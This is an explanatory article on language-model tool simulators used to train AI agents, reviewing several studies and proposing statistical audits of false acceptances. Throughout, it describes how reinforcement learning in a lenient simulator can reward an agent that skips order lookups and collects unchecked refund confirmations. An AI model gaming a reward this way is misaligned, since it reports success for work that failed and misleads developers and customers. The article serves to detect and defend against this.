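A response can also be only partly correct. In one test, a tool that looks up regulations received the number INVALID-REG-999. The simulator's response text identified the number as invalid, but the status field marked the call as passed. A script that checks only the status would miss the error, though an agent that reads the text would notice it.

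### Where an invented confirmation passes

In Lee and colleagues' system, a language model, GLM-5.1, writes the reply to each call that passes the input rules. A program then checks the reply's format. It accepts either a successful result or an error message, since either can be correct, so this check doesn't show whether the call should have succeeded. GLM-5.1 also checks the content of replies to calls that read data, but not replies to calls that change something.

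The researchers give two reasons for not judging the replies to these calls. The replies are typically simple acknowledgements, which the researchers think the format check fully covers, and judging them would double the model cost of the calls.

The first reason doesn't address whether the tool should have acknowledged the call at all. "Refund RF-90817 confirmed" has the right format whether or not order 48231 exists. Some replies also contain more than an acknowledgement. In the paper's example, removing an item from a shopping cart returns the new total, which a format check can't verify. As for cost, generating a whole run costs about $0.30, including the agent's own work, so judging these replies would add less than that.

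The judge can even make an invented refund harder to discover, because it checks later reads for consistency with earlier replies. If the agent checks the status of order 48231 after the false confirmation, the reply "Order not found" would contradict the history, so a judge that follows its instructions would reject that reply and require one that fits the refund.

The simulator's instructions also make false success more likely for careless agents. They call for an error message when earlier calls make a request clearly infeasible, such as deleting an item that is already gone. If the agent has listed the customer's orders and 48231 isn't among them, the simulator can use that list to refuse the refund. If the agent skipped the lookup, nothing in the history contradicts the number. The simulator would then report success for more of the careless agent's failures than of the careful agent's,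 so the careless policy can score higher even when a lookup carries no penalty.

The researchers measured the simulator's quality by having another model judge 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 runs. It rated 96.0% as valid, which leaves about one invalid reply per run. Among 469 reads whose correct answer depended on an earlier change, it accepted 88.7%. All 1,000 runs were successful and came from the finished dataset, so these figures probably overstate the simulator's quality. The judge also saw only the specification, the call and the history. None of these would contain the shop's full list of orders, so the judge could accept an invented refund as valid.

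As a final filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro votes three times on each completed run, and the researchers keep the runs that get a majority. When people checked 100 accepted runs, they disagreed with the verdict on eight. These reviewers applied the same criteria as the model and had no real app to compare with, so they could also miss an invented confirmation.

### Training on the checked runs

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on 13,506 of these runs and tested them in two environments that run real code: AppWorld, which has nine everyday apps, and OfficeBench, which has the office programs that Li and colleagues used. They also trained models on runs from a simulator that couldn't access earlier calls, so it had no record of what the agent had already deleted. The table gives the results for the largest of the newer models, Qwen3.5-9B.

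| Training data | AppWorld, normal tasks | AppWorld, harder tasks | OfficeBench, two applications | OfficeBench, three applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| Simulator without history | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| Full simulator | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |

The full simulator produced the better agent in all 28 comparisons across the seven models. Consistency with earlier steps therefore matters a lot. But on AppWorld, the simulator without history still produced most of the improvement, so an agent can learn a good deal from a simulator that can't recognise a repeated deletion as an error.

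The experiments don't establish whether the checks helped, because the researchers didn't train a model on runs produced without them. Fine-tuning is also a weak test of the effects of leniency. The small models copied GLM-5.1, which solves 86.5% of the normal AppWorld tasks, and copying a competent agent doesn't teach a model to exploit the simulator's errors. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator would reward any behaviour that produced a confirmation no judge had checked and got past the final filter.

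### Simulators built from recorded runs

Tool descriptions often omit some of the reasons a tool may refuse a call. Long and colleagues therefore use a language model to extract the rules from recorded runs. They store the rules in a "worldbook", along with references to the steps behind each rule, the recorded steps with their real replies, and a list of actions and state variables. A separate record tracks the state of the current run. The simulator consults both before it answers and is prompted to reproduce the errors and failures of the real environment.

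In ALFWorld, this removed nearly all the false successes that plain prompting produced. When the agent typed the unsupported "put" command, the simulator replied that nothing had happened and kept the object in the agent's hands. The agent checked its inventory, asked for help, found the valid "move" command in the list and finished the task. The same commands also worked in the real game.

The results were weaker in SciWorld. The plainly prompted simulator reported success in 37 of 40 runs, but at most 18 of those succeeded on replay, so at least 51% of the reported successes were false. With the worldbook, it reported 35 successes, of which at most 24 succeeded on replay, so at least 31% were still false.

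The recorded runs may explain part of the difference. The ALFWorld worldbook came from 40 successful runs, but those runs evidently included some rejected commands, because the worldbook has rules for invalid commands and for trying to pick up an object with full hands. The SciWorld worldbook came from 30 ideal solutions to measurement tasks, which probably contain few mistakes. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

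The method could also let false successes through. Under the prompt for reviewing rules, a rule that an action succeeds can count as supported even if the records contain no failure of that action. A worldbook built from accepted refunds could therefore include a well-supported rule for confirming refunds and none for refusing them.

The simulator also treats anything missing from its record as unknown. In the terminal, its instructions forbid it to say a file doesn't exist just because the file hasn't come up yet. This prevents false failures, since most files on a computer never appear in the transcript. But in the shop, the same principle would give the simulator no reason to refuse order 48231.

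Before each step takes effect, a program checks the proposed state changes against the declared variables, rules and constraints. If the program rejects the changes, it discards them but keeps the message to the agent. In the shop, the order would stay unrefunded while the agent read that the refund had gone through. A stricter setting records a failure instead, but the reported runs didn't use it.

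Recorded examples helped more than the rules drawn from them. On terminal commands, adding only the rules and notes lowered the simulator's score by 1.1 points out of 100 (standard error 0.9), while adding only the recorded examples raised it by 2.5 points (standard error 0.9). Adding the rules to the examples raised it by another 0.7 points, which is within the noise. GPT-5.2 gave these scores for a mixture of format, accuracy and realism, so they don't measure leniency directly.

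### Correct answers from running code

A language model that judges a simulator can make the same mistake as the simulator. Liu and colleagues call this the circular validation problem and avoid it by taking the correct answers from the real tools.

They used this approach to train a simulator with 4 billion parameters on examples that included step-by-step reasoning through the tool's code. They report that it predicted states more accurately than all seven large models, the best of which got 42.3% right. They also used it in EnvScaler, where it raised the yield of generated environments by 6.8% and cut costs by more than 90%.

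Neither result shows that the simulator rejects the calls it should, since an empty list of changes gets the full score on a failing call. A higher yield could even result from leniency, because a simulator that accepts more calls may let more generated material pass.

Training on refused calls should reduce false acceptances, as training on failing replays did for robot models. A developer with a test copy of the tool can easily produce refusals by changing an order number in a recorded call and running it again. But this teaches the simulator only about errors it can detect from its input. Without the shop's orders, even a simulator trained on a thousand refusals can't know whether 48231 or 48213 is the real order number. The missing facts have to come from real data, as they did when *From Word to World* started its shopping runs from real search results.

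### Rescaling the reward against real runs

If a developer can do some real runs, they can also use them to correct the simulated reward. For example, if only 60% of simulated successes also succeed when replayed in the real environment, each one could count as 0.6 instead of 1. The average reward then matches the real average, but the simulator may still rank the wrong behaviour first.

A correction is monotone if it never ranks a policy above one that had a higher simulated score. In the earlier refund example, a simulator that turns 90% of real failures into successes scores the careful policy at 0.88 and the careless one at 0.93, although their real values are 0.70 and 0.30. The closest monotone fit to the real values gives both policies 0.50, which removes the careless policy's lead but can't put the careful policy ahead.

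Correcting individual runs doesn't solve this either. Suppose the developer replays equal numbers of runs from both policies. Per 100 runs, the careful policy has 98 simulated successes, of which 80 are real, and the careless policy has 93, of which 30 are real. Together, 110 of 191 simulated successes are real, so each one counts as 0.576. The careful policy still loses 0.1 for its lookup.

| How the score is calculated | Careful policy | Careless policy | Careful policy's lead |
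|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reward | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Every simulated success counts as 0.576 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| Successes with and without a lookup count differently | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Real runs | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The average of the two corrected scores is 0.50, which is exactly right. But the careless policy's lead has grown, because each success now adds less to the score while the penalty for the lookup is unchanged.

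The third row restores the correct order by assigning 0.82 (80/98) to simulated successes with a lookup and 0.32 (30/93) to those without one. Two runs with the same simulated reward can now get different corrected rewards, which a monotone rescaling can't do. The developer has to know that the lookup matters and replay enough runs of both kinds. If the agent exploits an error that nobody has thought of, its false successes stay mixed with the genuine ones.

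The correction also goes out of date during training. If 10% of the runs come from the careless policy, 77% of simulated successes are real, but if 90% do, only 37% are. A developer who keeps using the first figure will overestimate the agent more and more. Measuring the share of real successes repeatedly gives a warning, because a steady fall suggests that training is moving towards false successes.

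### An audit with fresh invalid calls

An audit can measure the false-acceptance rate directly. The developer collects calls that the real tool refuses, presents them to the simulator in the same situations and counts how many it accepts. If the true rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false acceptance in n calls is

(1 − p)^n

To claim with 95% confidence that a simulator falsely accepts fewer than 5% of invalid calls, a developer needs to test 59 invalid calls and find no false acceptances. A simulator with a rate of exactly 5% would pass this test 4.8% of the time, within the 5% allowed. With 58 calls, it would pass 5.1% of the time.

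This small audit often rejects good simulators. A simulator with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 calls without an error. A larger audit can allow a few errors and still support the same claim.

| False acceptances allowed | Invalid calls needed | Chance that a simulator with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

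The developer has to choose the number of allowed errors in advance, because adding calls after a failure until the result looks acceptable would make the audit too easy to pass.

The calls used to audit a simulator must come from the agent's current policy, because the false-acceptance rate depends on which invalid calls the agent makes. Suppose a simulator accepts every wrong order number but refuses every other kind of invalid call. If wrong numbers make up 2% of the invalid calls in old logs from a careful agent, an audit on those logs measures a false-acceptance rate of about 2%. Training then rewards refunds without a lookup, so the agent stops looking up orders. Once wrong numbers make up 60% of its invalid calls, the rate is 60%, even though the simulator hasn't changed, but an audit on the old logs would still give about 2%.

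Fresh invalid calls can be hard to collect. If 5% of the agent's calls are invalid, the developer has to examine about 1,180 calls to find 59. But the real tool doesn't always have to carry out the action. In the shop, a read-only query for the order and its delivery date is enough to establish whether a refund should fail. The developer should take no more than one invalid call from each run, because errors within a run tend to repeat. If the agent sends the same wrong number ten times and the simulator refuses it each time, the ten refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

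A simulator that passes one audit may still produce false successes later in training. If it wrongly accepts only one kind of invalid call, which makes up 1% of the invalid calls, it has a 55% chance of passing the 59-call audit. Later training may then make that kind of call common. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit as the agent changes, but each repetition gives a bad simulator another chance to pass by luck. A simulator that wrongly accepts 5% of invalid calls would pass at least one of ten independent audits about 40% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, each audit needs 103 calls without an error.

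The same method works for false failures. If the real tool accepts 59 calls and the simulator accepts all of them, the simulator's rate of wrong rejections is below 5% with the same confidence. Valid calls are easier to find, but running them changes the real system, so the developer needs a test copy of it or recent records of calls that succeeded.

The developer can check whole tasks by replaying 59 simulated successes in the real environment. If all of them succeed, the share of simulated successes that are false is below 5% with 95% confidence. This catches errors that tests of single calls miss, such as a refund that the simulator records incorrectly and then uses in later steps. The replayed runs must come from the current policy.
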